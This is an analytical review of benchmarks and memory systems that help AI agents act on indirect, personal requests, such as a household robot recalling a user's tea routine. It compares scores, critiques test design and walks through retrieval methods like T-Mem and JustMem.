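Language models wrote short cue dialogues, and people kept those worth remembering. A model then wrote triggers set at least a week later. The researchers told it to avoid the cue's nouns and verbs and to write something people could connect with the cue "but similarity-based retrievers cannot". They removed pairs that BM25 or an MPNet-family embedding model still scored as too similar. MEMENTO's retriever also belongs to the MPNet family. After another human check, they inserted the remaining pairs into long conversations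 from an older test, LoCoMo. This produced 401 questions, divided almost equally among causes, states of mind, goals and values.

These are some of the scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

| What GPT-4o received | Factual questions (LoCoMo) | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 62.99% | 21.05% |
| Results of the best embedding search | 45.32% | 15.55% |
| Memories from A-Mem, the best of three memory systems | 59.64% | 17.20% |

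The best score in the paper was 26.06%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) with the whole conversation in its prompt. Search clearly wasn't the main obstacle, because GPT-4o failed almost four times in five even when the cue was somewhere in its prompt, and the best search method lowered its score by only another 5.5 points. In InMind, by contrast, the model usually succeeded once it had the fact.

The difference is partly that InMind's control supplied the fact alone, while LoCoMo-Plus placed the cue in a long conversation. A run with only the cue and the trigger would show how much the length mattered. The scoring is also strict about remarks that don't ask for anything. A friendly reply about camping counts as wrong unless it takes account of the convertible, though many people would find it good. "I'm about to have tea" is also a remark, but the user wants something done, so it is easier to judge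 whether the agent met the need.

Newer systems have done better on the same questions. *JustMem* (2026) reports 62.59%, against 31.67% for the strongest system it was compared with, and *PreCoMem* (2026) reports 22.4% with GPT-4o answering. The original scores therefore don't show what a good memory system can do now.

### How far the results apply to a household agent

Models wrote 1,000 candidate tasks for InMind, under instructions that the fact and the indirect question should share no content words. The designers discarded 700 because BM25 or MiniLM still scored the fact and the question as an obvious match. Further checks reduced the remaining 300 to 113, and another 12 tasks came from experts, completing the set.

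The filter greatly affects what the scores mean. Suppose a search would have found the fact for all 700 discarded candidates and for none of the 300 that were kept. Its miss rate would then be 30% on the original pool but 100% on the tasks that were kept. The real figures are unknown, and even the original pool was not a sample of what people ask.

Li, Du and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that a pair with an obvious cue would test ordinary search, not the association they wanted to study. They add that the filter used only the content of the tasks and the background conversation, never a system's answers, so it could not favor tasks that the systems had failed. This is a fair defense of InMind as a test of one particular weakness. But MiniLM was used in the filter and was also one of the embedding models tested, so the filter was partly responsible for its poor results. The results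 with text-embedding-3-large are better evidence because that model was not used in the filter.

Many indirect household requests would probably have failed such a filter, because people talking about tea usually say "tea". For these requests, the miss rate could be close to the 3.5% that MEMENTO measured with explicit names, at least in a house with few records. The request "I'm flagging" is much more like an InMind question, and a search might miss the record most of the time.

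Phrases such as "the way I like" do little to help the search rank one record above another, because they apply equally well to the tea, the bed and the breakfast table.

Retrieval also depends on the size and contents of the memory store. InMind's plain search had to pick five pieces of conversation out of 487, most of them irrelevant chat. A household agent that keeps only task records has fewer records to search, but they are more alike. Many of the wrong ones concern cups, tables and routines, just as the right one does.

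## Turning a retrieved memory into the right plan

An agent can have the right record in its prompt and still do the wrong thing. In MEMENTO, where the software always supplied that record, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B nearly always identified the relevant preference when asked for it, but failed the tasks that depended on it much more often. Both models date from 2024, and most of the requests named the preference. Some newer models are much better at using a fact that shares no words with the question, but they were tested on questions about long texts, not on household tasks.

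### Four kinds of error

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* describes four kinds of error found in a sample of MEMENTO runs. It gives no counts, but it describes mistaken reliance on common sense as the most prominent error with personal objects. The tea examples below are illustrations, not runs from the paper.

| Error | How it might look with the tea routine | Likely effect of an indirect request |
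|---|---|---|
| Substituting common sense | The agent lays out tea, milk and biscuits on the kitchen table | More likely, because "I'm about to have tea" suggests what people usually have |
| Not noticing that the request is personal | It brings whichever cup is nearest | More likely, unless the request keeps a phrase such as "as I like" |
| Failing to locate the record | It looks for a preference but overlooks Monday's record among the five | More likely, because fewer words match |
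| Recalling the record inexactly | It uses the right table but doesn't put the cup next to the teapot | Little change, because the agent has already found the record |

Agents made mistakes with both personal objects and routines when they relied on common sense. When a user asked for toys to be ready for playtime, the agent put them on a table in the TV room, but according to this user's record they belonged on a bench. Common sense worked in some other cases. For an "afternoon refresh setup", an agent chose a jug and a cup without consulting the record, and those happened to be what the user wanted.

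The designers noticed that agents looked up the record directly when a request used a distinctive label such as "my go-to breakfast". With other routines, agents tended to reason about what would be sensible and treated the old records only as examples of how to work. If agents check their records because of the label, an indirect request removes that cue even when the record is available.

### The candle for a cozy evening

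The failed request to set up the candle for a cozy evening shows how hard such errors can be to diagnose. The user's routine was to put the candle on a chair first and then on a table, but the agent did the following:

1. It went to the TV room to look for a candle.
2. It found one on a table and picked it up.
3. It decided to put the candle on "a suitable surface in the tv room, such as the tv table".
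4. It put the candle there and failed the task.

None of the agent's thoughts mentioned a routine or an earlier task, which suggests that it relied on common sense. But the thoughts in the successful bedroom run didn't mention a record either, and that agent put the plant container and the statue next to each other on the correct chest of drawers, a combination that would have been hard to guess. A model can evidently use a record without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention of the candle routine doesn't prove that the agent ignored it.

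The run received 0% for completion although the candle ended up on a table, apparently because the table step counted only after the chair step. An agent that remembered the routine but skipped the chair would have received the same score, so the score can't be used to tell whether this agent remembered the routine.

This routine is also rather artificial, because GPT-4o had attached a personal habit to an existing task with two steps in a fixed order. Few people would care whether a candle is put on a chair before it is moved to a table, and many users would have accepted the result. Order matters more when one step affects the next, such as putting down a tablecloth before the cups.

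### Identifying a preference and acting on it

The designers also tested whether models could identify a preference without acting on it. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B a task's instruction and some old records, including the relevant one, and asked what personal knowledge was needed to carry out the instruction. GPT-4o then judged the answers against the gold memory.

| Model, both from 2024 | 1 record | 3 records | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records |
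|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98.71% | 98.28% | 96.98% | 95.69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 93.97% | 94.40% | 93.10% | 83.19% |

In the household tasks, every model's success rate fell as the number of records grew, for both personal objects and routines. Agents also relied more on common sense, especially for routines. The designers concluded that the models could find personal information in a long prompt but had difficulty applying it in a plan.

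The percentages in the table all fit a set of 232 questions, which is the number of tasks MEMENTO had before its designers dropped 31. On that basis, GPT-4o got 4 questions wrong with five records and Qwen got 13 wrong. In the main test, also with five records, GPT-4o failed 30 of the 201 tasks and Qwen failed 66. Some of those failures had nothing to do with memory, since GPT-4o failed 10 tasks and Qwen 18 even when the instructions stated everything. If the same numbers failed for reasons unrelated to memory in the main test, and each wrong answer accounted for one more failure, that would still leave about 16 failures for GPT-4o and 35 for Qwen in which the model could identify the preference but didn't carry it out.

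The gap is therefore real, but planning may not be its only cause. The model was told in the question that the instruction required personal knowledge. The agent's printed instructions cover exploring rooms, following the order of tasks and avoiding repeated actions, but not preferences. Some agents that could apply a preference may not have looked for one.

Answering a question about a routine is also easier than carrying it out. An answer such as "the user has a routine for the candle on cozy evenings" might satisfy the judge, but an agent needs to know the chair, the table and their order, and then keep to them over about 16 model calls. The designers don't report checking the judge's decisions against people's, and GPT-4o graded its own answers.

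The questions used MEMENTO's ordinary requests, so the high scores mostly concern explicit references such as "my favorite cup", which are easy to match with a record containing the same phrase. Asking the same question about the 30 reworded requests would help explain why GPT-4o failed eight of them. If it identified the preference in all eight, the failures would come from noticing or planning. If it couldn't, the indirect wording would be the more likely cause.

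The human baseline suggests that turning a record into a plan isn't inherently difficult. The four undergraduates completed all 20 of their tasks after only a ten-minute tutorial, including some that Llama 3.1 8B had failed even with GPT-4o's records. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out occasional faults in MEMENTO. If one task in ten were impossible, a random sample of 20 would still include no impossible tasks about 12% of the time. The participants may also have found it easier to notice that they needed the records, because people given five old records at the start of a task will probably assume they should use them.

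### Finding a fact in a long text without shared words

To handle an indirect request, the model must connect two pieces of text that are separated by other material and may have no words in common. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) tests this ability on its own by hiding one sentence in a long text made of book excerpts and asking a question that avoids the sentence's wording.

For example, the text might include the fact that Stuart has been vegan for years, followed by the question "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" Answering it requires knowing that brandade is a fish dish and that vegans don't eat fish. In an easier version, the question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, which takes one inference instead of two. Responding to "I'm flagging" requires a similar chain, from tiredness to caffeine to this user's tea.

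GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. Models did worse when a question needed two inferences, and much better when it repeated wording from the hidden sentence.

Longer inputs continued to lower the scores of some later models. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, scored 94.7% with 250 tokens and 45.6% with 32,000. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000.

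The best recent models do far better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa for texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and required models to cite the lines behind their answers. In one version, the text also contained a second sentence with the supporting general knowledge. These are the shares of tests in which models cited the main fact, such as the sentence about Stuart:

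| Model | Released | Cited the main fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 95.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 26.1% |

A model can answer correctly without giving a citation, so the lower figures may understate how often it used the fact. The test also covered only two kinds of fact, two character names and four positions in the text. Even so, the results for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mean that NoLiMa's 2024 scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

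In another version, the second sentence contradicted general knowledge, and models had to follow the text. An agent faces a similar choice between a user's record and common sense. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept high answer accuracy, and GLM-5.2 fell only from 79% to 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. A preference for keeping toys on a bench doesn't contradict any fact, so household requests may be easier in this respect. MEMENTO's most prominent error could well be rarer in the strongest models, though this test can't confirm that for an agent that also has to plan.

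### Similar records and longer prompts

Irrelevant material does more harm when it resembles the request. When Modarressi and colleagues added to the text a sentence that repeated a word from the question but didn't answer it, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. They define effective length as the longest text at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. In a household, a record about washing the tea towels could have the same effect on a request for tea.

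Dissimilar material seems easy for models to ignore. When Banerjee and colleagues surrounded the relevant facts with others that shared little wording with them, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly, even at 1 million characters. Those questions also differed from NoLiMa's in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A robustness test in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* supports this. Mixing unrelated steps from other houses into GPT-4o's records lowered its success rate only from 80.6% to 78.6%, a difference of four tasks. Removing every step in which the agent had put something down didn't lower it at all. GPT-4o could evidently tolerate some noise and gaps in the records, but it still needed them, since it did much worse in another experiment with only the users' instructions. By contrast, the improved searches that brought in more closely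 related records often lowered success.

A longer input can also reduce a model's performance even when nothing in it is distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy had dropped by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the researchers inserted blank space instead of text, and even when they blocked the model from attending to the inserted material.

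The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, it lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics, 1 on multiple-choice questions and none on simple sums. Judging by the printed runs, five MEMENTO records might take up 4,000 or 5,000 tokens, and twenty about four times as many. Length alone therefore probably explains little of GPT-4o's decline as records were added. It may explain more of Llama 3.1 8B's decline, since much of the small models' loss occurred within 7,000 tokens.

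Shortening the prompt helps only if the right record stays in it. In *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026), a model selected passages from NoLiMa's texts before answering. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model, from 1.0% to 24.83%. As the model selected more passages, accuracy first rose, because the selection was more likely to include the hidden sentence, and then fell, because it also included more distractors. A household agent faces the same trade-off when choosing k, the number of records to retrieve.

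### When the request doesn't signal a preference

In MEMENTO's generalization test, Qwen's percent complete rose by about 11 points when the instructions moved a known routine to a new place and included a cue such as "this time". The cue implies an earlier occasion, so it may have helped the agent recognize that a preference applied.

That rise is weak evidence. The reported success rates fit a test of only 12 tasks, in which Qwen would have failed three with either wording. Its failed tasks averaged about 43% with the new wording, up from zero, so the whole improvement could be partial credit on three tasks. The new instructions also stated the destination, which the agent previously had to find in its records, and that alone could explain some of the partial credit. GPT-4o failed two of the 12 despite the cue.

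Pal and colleagues provide better evidence that it helps to tell a model what to look for. When they added definitions of several categories of information to NoLiMa's prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on texts of only 250 tokens rose from 81.2% to 91.3%. A sentence can't have been hard to find in so short a text, so the definitions probably helped the model make the connection. They were also a strong hint, because the researchers had derived the categories from the keywords behind the hidden facts.

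"I'm about to have tea" contains no cue of this kind. A developer could supply one in the agent's standing instructions, such as an instruction to check for a relevant preference before choosing an object or a place. The agent could also write down the preference before planning. Du and colleagues found that having GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence before solving a problem raised its scores by up to 4% on RULER, a test of long prompts. With this step, every task would begin with MEMENTO's question, which the models answered so well. The agent would need to be free to answer that no preference applies, or it might infer a routine from every remark about tea.

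### WorldLines: household plans from several days of history

MEMENTO resets the house between the two attempts, but people in a real home move things and change settings in the meantime. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such changes. Language models generated several days of life in simulated homes, including conversations, chores and device settings, while a program checked that each action was possible and recorded its effects. In one example, a user going to the gym says they want to watch a movie afterwards "in the living room as usual" and have something to eat, and adds that there is fresh fruit in the refrigerator. The robot has to combine the user's habit with the schedule and the current state of the house.

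The researchers tested five memory systems on 310 questions about the past and 21 planning tasks. On average, a plan required 7.6 actions and depended on 3.1 remembered facts about the state of the house. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, wrote the answers from at most five retrieved records. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Memory system | Questions | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.713 | 0.684 |
| A-Mem | 0.575 | 0.542 |
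| Mem0 | 0.554 | 0.526 |
| GraphMem | 0.457 | 0.481 |
| MemoryOS | 0.312 | 0.337 |

ObsMem, which the researchers designed, keeps a history of each object's state and records whether the robot saw a change or only heard about it. The other systems often found the right session but not the right event within it. A-Mem, for example, retrieved at least one relevant session for 83.9% of questions, but on average only 35.5% of the events needed for an answer.

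One case resembles MEMENTO's inexact recall. Bob's weekend coffee routine was set for 08:30, but one night he mistakenly set the timer to 04:00, and the robot corrected it to 07:00. When the researchers asked what time Bob had set by mistake, the system using Mem0 answered 08:30, giving the time of the routine instead of the time he set that night. The opposite error would matter more for preferences, since an agent might treat how the user had tea on one unusual afternoon as how they always have it.

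Unlike MEMENTO, WorldLines shows no clear gap between answering and planning. Each system's two scores differ by no more than about 0.03. But the plan score gives partial credit for qualities such as sensible order and use of memory, and the researchers scored the plans without running them on a robot, so a plan could score 0.7 and still leave the cup on the wrong table. The systems also had to find their own evidence, so missing records may have limited both answers and plans. Giving the planner the right events would separate retrieval failures from planning failures. InMind did this for questions by putting the relevant fact in the prompt.

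With 21 plans, A-Mem and Mem0 differ by about a third of one plan, and ObsMem leads A-Mem by about three plans.

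## Ways of storing preferences so that indirect requests can reach them

The memory systems in WorldLines all received the same household events but recorded different details about them. To handle an indirect request, an agent must have stored the preference and be able to find it from the user's words. Two systems from 2026 do much better than earlier ones when the cue is only loosely related to the memory, but their developers tested them on conversations, not household tasks.

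### What a record keeps

Some memory systems lose a user's preference while storing it. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents, which operate a browser for a user, on requests such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". The agent has to work out the genre from the user's browsing history. Language-model agents produced these histories by acting as invented users on live websites.

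Two of the tested memory systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, came from work on learning procedures. AWM turns past sessions into reusable workflows, and ReasoningBank turns them into written lessons. In one example, four of a user's past sessions showed an interest in the category "Moloco Ads", and the user then asked for an article in their area of interest. AWM's workflows explained how to find the blog and click a category filter but left the category blank. ReasoningBank's lessons mentioned only "specific product lines". Both systems had drawn on the right sessions, so a better search would not have helped.

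Yang and colleagues' own system, PACMEM, stores two kinds of entry. A factual memory describes one episode, with its time, web addresses and actions. A preference memory describes what a group of similar episodes has in common. These are the success rates on preference requests that involved a single website:

| Model | No history | AWM | ReasoningBank | PACMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.0% | 21.6% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
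| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 1.9% | 32.1% | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | 2.0% | 28.0% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

AWM and ReasoningBank did far better than a setup with no history, so they must have kept the preference at least some of the time. Each of their memories also included a web address, which may sometimes have revealed the category.

Condensing the history did not always help. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B the relevant sessions in raw form, it succeeded on 84.5% of the same kind of request, compared with 53.6% for PACMEM. The raw sessions evidently contained enough information to identify the preference when the model did not have to find those sessions itself. PACMEM did better on requests that referred to particular past visits across two or three websites, succeeding on 39.0% compared with 15.9% for the model given raw sessions.

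A household record also shows the agent how to do the job. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* compared three record formats on 30 MEMENTO tasks: MEMENTO's usual full records, summaries that copied the instruction and described the agent's main steps in two or three sentences, and the instruction alone. GPT-4o produced the original runs and the summaries for all four models, so no model had to rely on records of its own poor attempts.

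| Model, all from 2024 | Full record | Summary | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | 25 (83.3%) | 15 (50.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20 (66.7%) | 21 (70.0%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 (63.3%) | 13 (43.3%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 (43.3%) | 11 (36.7%) | 7 (23.3%) |

With summaries in place of full action traces, the two large models completed almost as many tasks, while the two small ones completed fewer. The paper explains that small models need the full trace as a worked example. Most of the evidence for this comes from Llama, which completed six fewer tasks with summaries. That drop would be statistically significant only if Llama completed no tasks with summaries that it had failed with full traces. Qwen 2.5 7B completed only two fewer.

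Keeping only the instruction had a much clearer effect. GPT-4o completed ten fewer tasks than with full records, a significant difference however its individual gains and losses were distributed (McNemar's test, p < 0.05). Yet all three formats preserved the preference, because the user states it in the instruction. Including two or three sentences about what the agent had done raised GPT-4o's total from 15 tasks to 25.

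### MEMENTO's user profile memory

MEMENTO keeps the full records because they were useful, and adds a separate user profile memory. This memory is a three-level graph with the user at the top, pieces of personal knowledge in the middle, and the elements that make up this knowledge at the bottom.

Each knowledge node has a type (object semantics or user pattern), an alias such as "my favorite cup", and a description. The elements are objects, locations and patterns, where a pattern is one action, such as placing a cup on a table. Hierarchical edges connect the levels: a user "refers to" knowledge, knowledge "entails" patterns or is "composed of" objects, and a pattern "targets" objects and locations. Temporal edges labeled "before" put patterns in order.

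When the user gives a new instruction, the system updates the graph as follows:

1. The language model extracts each piece of personal knowledge, its type and its elements.
2. The software takes the part of the graph with that type and searches it for nodes similar to the new knowledge and elements.
3. The model reads the matches, along with everything linked to them, and decides whether the instruction adds knowledge or changes it.
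4. For an addition, the model creates a knowledge node. For a change, it deletes the old knowledge node and writes a new one.
5. It reuses an existing object or location node if the similarity score passes a threshold, and otherwise creates another.

Monday's tea instruction might produce this graph:

| Node | Type | Content | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | User | The user's name | Refers to k1 |
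| k1 | Knowledge (user pattern) | Alias: "afternoon tea routine". Description: teapot and white cup together on the living-room table | Entails p1 and p2 |
| p1 | Pattern | Place the teapot on the living-room table | Targets o1 and l1; before p2 |
| p2 | Pattern | Place the white cup on the living-room table, next to the teapot | Targets o2 and l1 |
| o1 | Object | Teapot | None going out |
| o2 | Object | White cup | None going out |
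| l1 | Location | Living-room table | None going out |

The graph also records that the teapot comes before the cup, although this user never asked for a particular order. If the user later mentions that the white cup was a present from their grandmother, a second knowledge node can link to o2, and the agent would then treat the grandmother's cup and the cup for tea as the same object.

### Two requests for tea

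To answer a request, the system extracts the personal knowledge mentioned in the request, searches the graph for matches, follows the edges from each match, and has the language model rewrite the result as ordinary text. The table shows how an explicit request and a causal hint go through these steps.

| Step | "Can you set my afternoon tea time routine?" | "I'm flagging and it's a long evening. Could you put out what gets me going again?" | Depends on similarity |
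|---|---|---|---|
| The model extracts the knowledge and its type | "Afternoon tea time routine", a user pattern | Perhaps "what gets me going again", which could be a pattern or an object | No |
| The software selects nodes of that type | k1 is among them | k1 is among them only if the model chose "user pattern" | No |
| The software searches those nodes | The phrase almost matches k1's alias | The phrase shares no words with k1, and an evening routine may score higher | **Yes** |
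| The software follows the edges | It reaches the teapot, the cup and the table | It reaches them only if the search found k1 | No |
| The model rewrites the result as text | The agent reads where each thing goes | The agent reads this, or a description of some other routine | No |

After the search finds k1, the edges lead to the rest of the routine. POLAR's graph is similar in that it starts with a similarity search and then follows links. Both therefore still depend on the similarity search, which is the weak step for an indirect request. The extraction step could help if the model turned "what gets me going again" into "a drink for when I'm tired", which is closer to tea, but the published procedure doesn't include this rewording.

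Such a search doesn't need to be very accurate while the user has taught the agent only a few routines. The average MEMENTO house has about nine user patterns, so if each house has its own graph, five patterns picked at random would include the right one more than half the time.

### What the profile memory improved

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* tested the profile with the same four 2024 models as the record-format experiment. Each model built its own graph and received up to five entries from it, along with five full records. In the paper's chart of the results, all four models improved on both single-memory and joint-memory tasks, with the largest gains on user patterns.

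The gold memory was always among the five full records, so the profile mostly repeated information already in the prompt. The profile probably helped because it stated the preference briefly and separately from the long log of actions. This fits the earlier finding that models could identify a preference in their records but often failed to act on it.

The experiment didn't compare the graph with a plain list of the same preferences, which might have worked as well, so it doesn't show that the agent needed a graph. If such a list were always in the prompt, like the profile in InMind, the agent would not need the similarity search.

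### Reworded knowledge and reworded objects

A second experiment tested whether the system could connect paraphrased instructions with what it had already stored in the graph. Three undergraduates wrote the paraphrases by rewording instructions from one house.

The first ten instructions each reworded a piece of knowledge. For example, "Favorite relaxation candle" became "The candle I always use to relax", and "Bedtime setup" became "Nighttime setup before going to bed". The system correctly decided whether to add or update in all ten cases. With only ten cases, its true accuracy could be as low as about 70%.

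The other ten reworded objects and locations. The system handled 15 of 20 such references correctly (75%) and created a duplicate node for the other five:

| Existing node | Duplicate |
|---|---|
| mouse pad | mouse mat |
| clock | alarm clock |
| kitchen counter | countertop at kitchen |
| another shelf | separate shelf |
| android figure which is a black and white android panda figure | black and white Android Panda Figurine |

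Some of these duplicates are hard to blame on the system, because "another shelf" and "separate shelf" could easily be different shelves. But the list doesn't include "spud", which replaced "potato" in one instruction, so unusual words didn't always cause trouble. A duplicate can break the links that make the graph useful. If the agent stores "white mug" separately from "white cup", it may record under one name that the grandmother gave it and under the other that it goes with tea, with no link between the two.

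These tests measured how the system updates its graph, not whether an agent can carry out an indirect request. The rewordings were all paraphrases, with no contextual cues or causal hints. The designers have not published results for the profile memory on their 30 indirect tasks.

### T-Mem: writing down future cues in advance

One way to reach a memory through a weak cue is to guess the cue beforehand. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for chat assistants that does this when it stores a conversation. A language model divides the conversation into scenes, each covering one event, and extracts individual facts called items. It then writes short "triggers" that act as extra search entries for each scene and item.

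| Trigger | Belongs to | Content | Possible trigger for the tea routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | An item | A broader category | Hot drink ritual |
| Bridge | An item | A situation in which the fact would matter | Low energy late in the day |
| Scene | A scene | Its situation, objects, event and emotion | The user wants the teapot and cup side by side |
| Horizon | A scene | A future situation in which the scene would matter | The user is tired but has to keep going |

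With the last of these in memory, "I'm flagging" would only have to resemble a sentence about being tired, rather than one about a teapot and a kitchen counter. The search would still use similarity, but the stored text would be closer to the request.

The search works from broad to narrow:

1. It selects the 15 topics that best match the request.
2. It collects the scenes under those topics and adds any that the scene-level triggers reach, even if their topic didn't match. It keeps five scenes.
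3. It collects the items linked to those scenes and adds any whose own triggers have a similarity of at least 0.85 to the request. It keeps 15 items.
4. It gives the scenes and items to the answering model, with a general profile of the speaker.

To combine several rankings, the system uses reciprocal rank fusion:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

The sum has one term for each ranking. When the search uses triggers, it ranks scenes separately by their dialogue, their Scene triggers and their Horizon triggers. A good match on one kind of trigger can make up for poor matches in the other two rankings. If the tea scene comes 30th by dialogue and by Scene triggers but first by Horizon triggers, its score is 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/61 = 0.0386, slightly more than the 0.0375 of a scene that comes 20th in all three.

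T-Mem scored 74.81% (300 of 401 questions) on LoCoMo-Plus, where later messages share little wording with the memories they depend on. HyperMem, the strongest earlier system compared, scored 48.63%. GPT-4o (2024) generated the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) built T-Mem's memory. In one question, a user who had been saving vacation days for a month-long trip to Japan later says that local historical sites are rewarding "without needing a passport". T-Mem found the earlier conversation through a Horizon trigger about the travel plan.

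Guo and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | LoCoMo-Plus | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 74.81% | 0 |
| Without Entity and Bridge triggers | 74.56% | 0.25 |
| Without Scene triggers | 70.07% | 4.74 |
| Without Horizon triggers | 62.34% | 12.47 |
| Without Scene and Horizon triggers | 52.62% | 22.19 |

Removing both scene-level triggers lowered the score by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so each kind seems to partly compensate for the loss of the other. Horizon triggers mattered most, which supports the idea of preparing for future cues. The ablation provides little evidence about Bridge triggers, which may be better suited to a household fact such as "tea is the user's afternoon drink". Removing both item-level kinds changed the score by one question. According to the paper, LoCoMo-Plus favors scene-level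 memory because each of its cues is a short dialogue.

T-Mem may also suit LoCoMo-Plus particularly well. Three of its authors helped create the benchmark, and its prompt for scene-level triggers takes two short turns of dialogue as input, much like the benchmark's cues. A test on household records would show how well the approach carries over. T-Mem would probably fail when nobody would have predicted the user's reason at the time of storage.

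Writing the triggers takes a lot of computation. Building the memory for ten long conversations required 9,689 model calls and 15.6 million tokens. Mem0, which only extracts facts, used 12.2 million tokens for the same conversations. The computation might be easier to justify for a household agent, which would store a routine once and could use it for years.

### JustMem: deciding how to search for each request

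*JustMem* puts less work into storage and adapts the search to each question. It breaks every conversation session into short "cards", each containing one fact, event or preference and a link to the original conversation. A single model call produces all the cards for a session, and they average fewer than 20 tokens each.

When a question arrives, a planning model makes two yes-or-no predictions: whether the evidence is spread over several memories (d), and whether the answer needs details that a short card may have lost (f). A fixed rule then chooses one of three methods:

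- **LOOKUP** (d = 0, f = 0) searches with the original question and keeps the ten best cards.
- **COMPOSE** (d = 1, f = 0) also searches with up to two rewritten questions, pools the results, and keeps the ten cards that best match the original question.
- **REPLAY** (f = 1) finds relevant cards and follows their links to the original conversation.

For "I'm flagging", COMPOSE might add a search for "what the user drinks when tired", which could find a card about tea. That card would still have to rank among the ten best matches for "I'm flagging". The planner also has instructions to preserve the entities in the question and not to predict the answer, which may discourage it from mentioning tea.

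JustMem scored 62.59% on LoCoMo-Plus (251 of 401 questions), while the strongest baseline, MemOS, scored 31.67% (127 questions). GPT-4.1-mini built the memory, answered the questions and judged the answers. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the comparison left out the strong competitors HyperMem, T-Mem and LightMem. LightMem almost equaled JustMem on the ordinary LoCoMo questions. The label "MemOS" may also be a mistake, because the LoCoMo score listed beside it is exactly the one that the paper's main results give for MemoryOS, a different system.

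The ablations come from two other tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, both of which ask about past conversations:

| What changed | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking whole sessions → ranking individual cards | LoCoMo | 69.09% → 79.81% |
| Original question only → added rewritten questions | LoCoMo | 75.91% → 77.86% |
| Original question only → added rewritten questions | LongMemEval-S | 71.20% → 76.60% |
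| REPLAY for every question → a method chosen for each question | LongMemEval-S | 63.40% → 83.40% |

COMPOSE, the best fixed method, scored 76.60% when used for every LongMemEval-S question. Choosing a method per question scored almost seven points higher. According to the paper, small cards and broader searches may also explain the result on LoCoMo-Plus. That is plausible, but without an ablation on LoCoMo-Plus, it is unclear which part helped with weak cues.

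JustMem used about 53,000 tokens to build the memory for one LoCoMo conversation, roughly a thirtieth of what T-Mem used with the same model, and about 1,300 tokens to plan and answer each question. These counts leave out the embedding and reranking models. T-Mem scored 12 points higher on LoCoMo-Plus, but the two papers used different answering models and judges, which may explain part of the difference.

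### When a routine changes and comes back

A stored preference may stop applying for a while. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates homes in which one resident falls ill, recovers and falls ill again. During the illness, a drinking glass that is usually in the kitchen is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. The robot has to find objects by checking up to three rooms, and nobody tells it that anyone is sick.

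The simplest method, "last-seen", recorded every room where the robot had seen an object, and the robot checked the most recent one first. The other four methods used Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. Two of them, the claim store and the ACE-style playbook, relied on notes that the model revised each night. In the third, the model could read both its notes and the history of sightings, and in the fourth it had only the history.

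| Method | First room correct, ten homes | Drop when the illness began, three homes | Drop when it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and notes | 85.6% | 57 points | 29 points |
| History only | 85.2% | 47 points | 25 points |
| Last-seen | 82.1% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Claim store | 77.0% | 51 points | 48 points |
| ACE-style playbook | 76.0% | 66 points | 63 points |

The drops are measured only on objects that changed rooms, and compare the first day of each illness with the four days before it. Methods with the sighting history did about twice as well at avoiding the second drop as the first, while those with only notes improved little. When the researchers deleted all sightings from the first illness, the second drop for last-seen went back up to 61 points, which shows that it had been reusing information from the first illness. The comparison includes only 4 to 11 questions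 per home on the day the illness returned, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

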